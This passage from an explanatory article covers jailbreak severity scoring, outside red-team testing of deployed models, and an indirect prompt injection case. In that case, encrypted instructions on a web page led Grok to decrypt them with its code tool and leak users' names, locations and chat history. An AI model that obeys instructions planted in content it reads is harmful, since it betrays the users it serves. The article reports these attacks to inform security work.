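Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Anthropic published an early version after the relaunch. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores for four properties:

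- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors may raise the resulting level but can't lower it. A finding with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right, the Amazon report would probably be CJS-0, although it would count as a success in an ordinary attack success rate.

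Measuring capability gain is a sensible correction to success rates, which treat a trivial answer and a dangerous one alike. But the gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that discovered it in December 2021 would have scored high, while one that finds it today scores zero. By the same logic, a jailbreak would be rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weak safeguards. That correctly describes the risk one model adds, but it could let standards slip across the industry, and the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would be used to assess.

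In its relaunch announcement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry. The company thinks full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible and expects people to find more of them. It says it aims to find and fix the major ones before malicious actors can use them.

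### What outsiders can check

Much of the evidence about deployed systems comes from organisations with something to gain. Anthropic ran or paid for most of the tests of its classifiers and withholds some details for security reasons. Its rebuttal of the Amazon report is public, but the government did not publish its order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

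Security firms have an incentive to alarm their customers. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, written for 0DIN, Hall (2026) reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The downward trend is informative because it runs against that incentive. But the shutdown cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum, and the count doesn't show how harmful the answers were.

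An academic test had similar results. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising requests in fixed ways almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts in response to failures, as Nasr and colleagues would predict. Franco (2026) later added Fable 5.1 to the comparison. The weights of these models are private, so none of the attacks could have used their gradients.

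Whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. In the two-month test, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced answers to all ten questions. Cunningham and colleagues later defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of target questions in a domain. Nine reports from the two-month test contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They might qualify under the later definition, although many of their answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

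*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives another reason for such disputes. Some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, so a model can look robust in its developer's report while users still post embarrassing screenshots on launch day. The time needed to jailbreak a model also varied by developer, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

Some safeguards are hard to test. Fortune (2026) reported that one restriction on Fable 5, affecting AI researchers and developers, weakened the model's answers without any notice to the user. An outside tester who receives a poor answer can't easily tell whether the cause is the model's lack of ability, the jailbreak, or the safeguard.

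### A web page that gives orders

In August 2026, the security firm Adversa AI published an attack on assistants that summarise web pages. Paganini (2026), in *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft*, credits it to the researcher Rony Utevsky. The attack used a web page containing encrypted instructions, which the assistant's safety checks couldn't read. The assistant decrypted them with its own code-running tool and treated the decrypted text as trustworthy.

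When a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok to summarise such a page, it could leak the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and past conversations, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026). The user saw no warning and didn't have to click on anything. xAI had known about the attack since June, but it still worked on 20 August, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). Google had improved Gemini's protection but hadn't fully fixed the problem. Adversa, which also sells services, withheld the full details because Grok was still vulnerable.

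The attack begins with a request for a summary, but it has little in common with swapping a word in a news article. The attacker wrote the page, so there is no original to stay close to and no perturbation budget applies. Grok could also, in principle, write an accurate summary while sending the user's data elsewhere, in which case ROUGE would not detect the attack.

The Grok case is indirect prompt injection rather than a jailbreak in the narrow sense, because the user wanted an ordinary summary and was the victim. The Gemini version is closer to a jailbreak, because the hidden instructions got the model to write content it normally refuses to write. If the user had planted those instructions, it would be a jailbreak delivered through a document.

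In work that Willison summarised in June, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models infer a text's source partly from its style, which may explain why models mistake text in a document for instructions. When the researchers reworded injected text so that it kept its meaning but no longer resembled the model's own reasoning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Here a model's sensitivity to wording directly affects its security, as it does with optimised suffixes. But a test that swaps synonyms in news articles would not reveal this weakness, because those articles contain no instructions for the model.

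Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's scans found 32% more malicious hidden instructions on web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025, but no sign of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that a site's owners and contributors can also plant instructions, so summarising a page can be dangerous even if nobody has hacked it.
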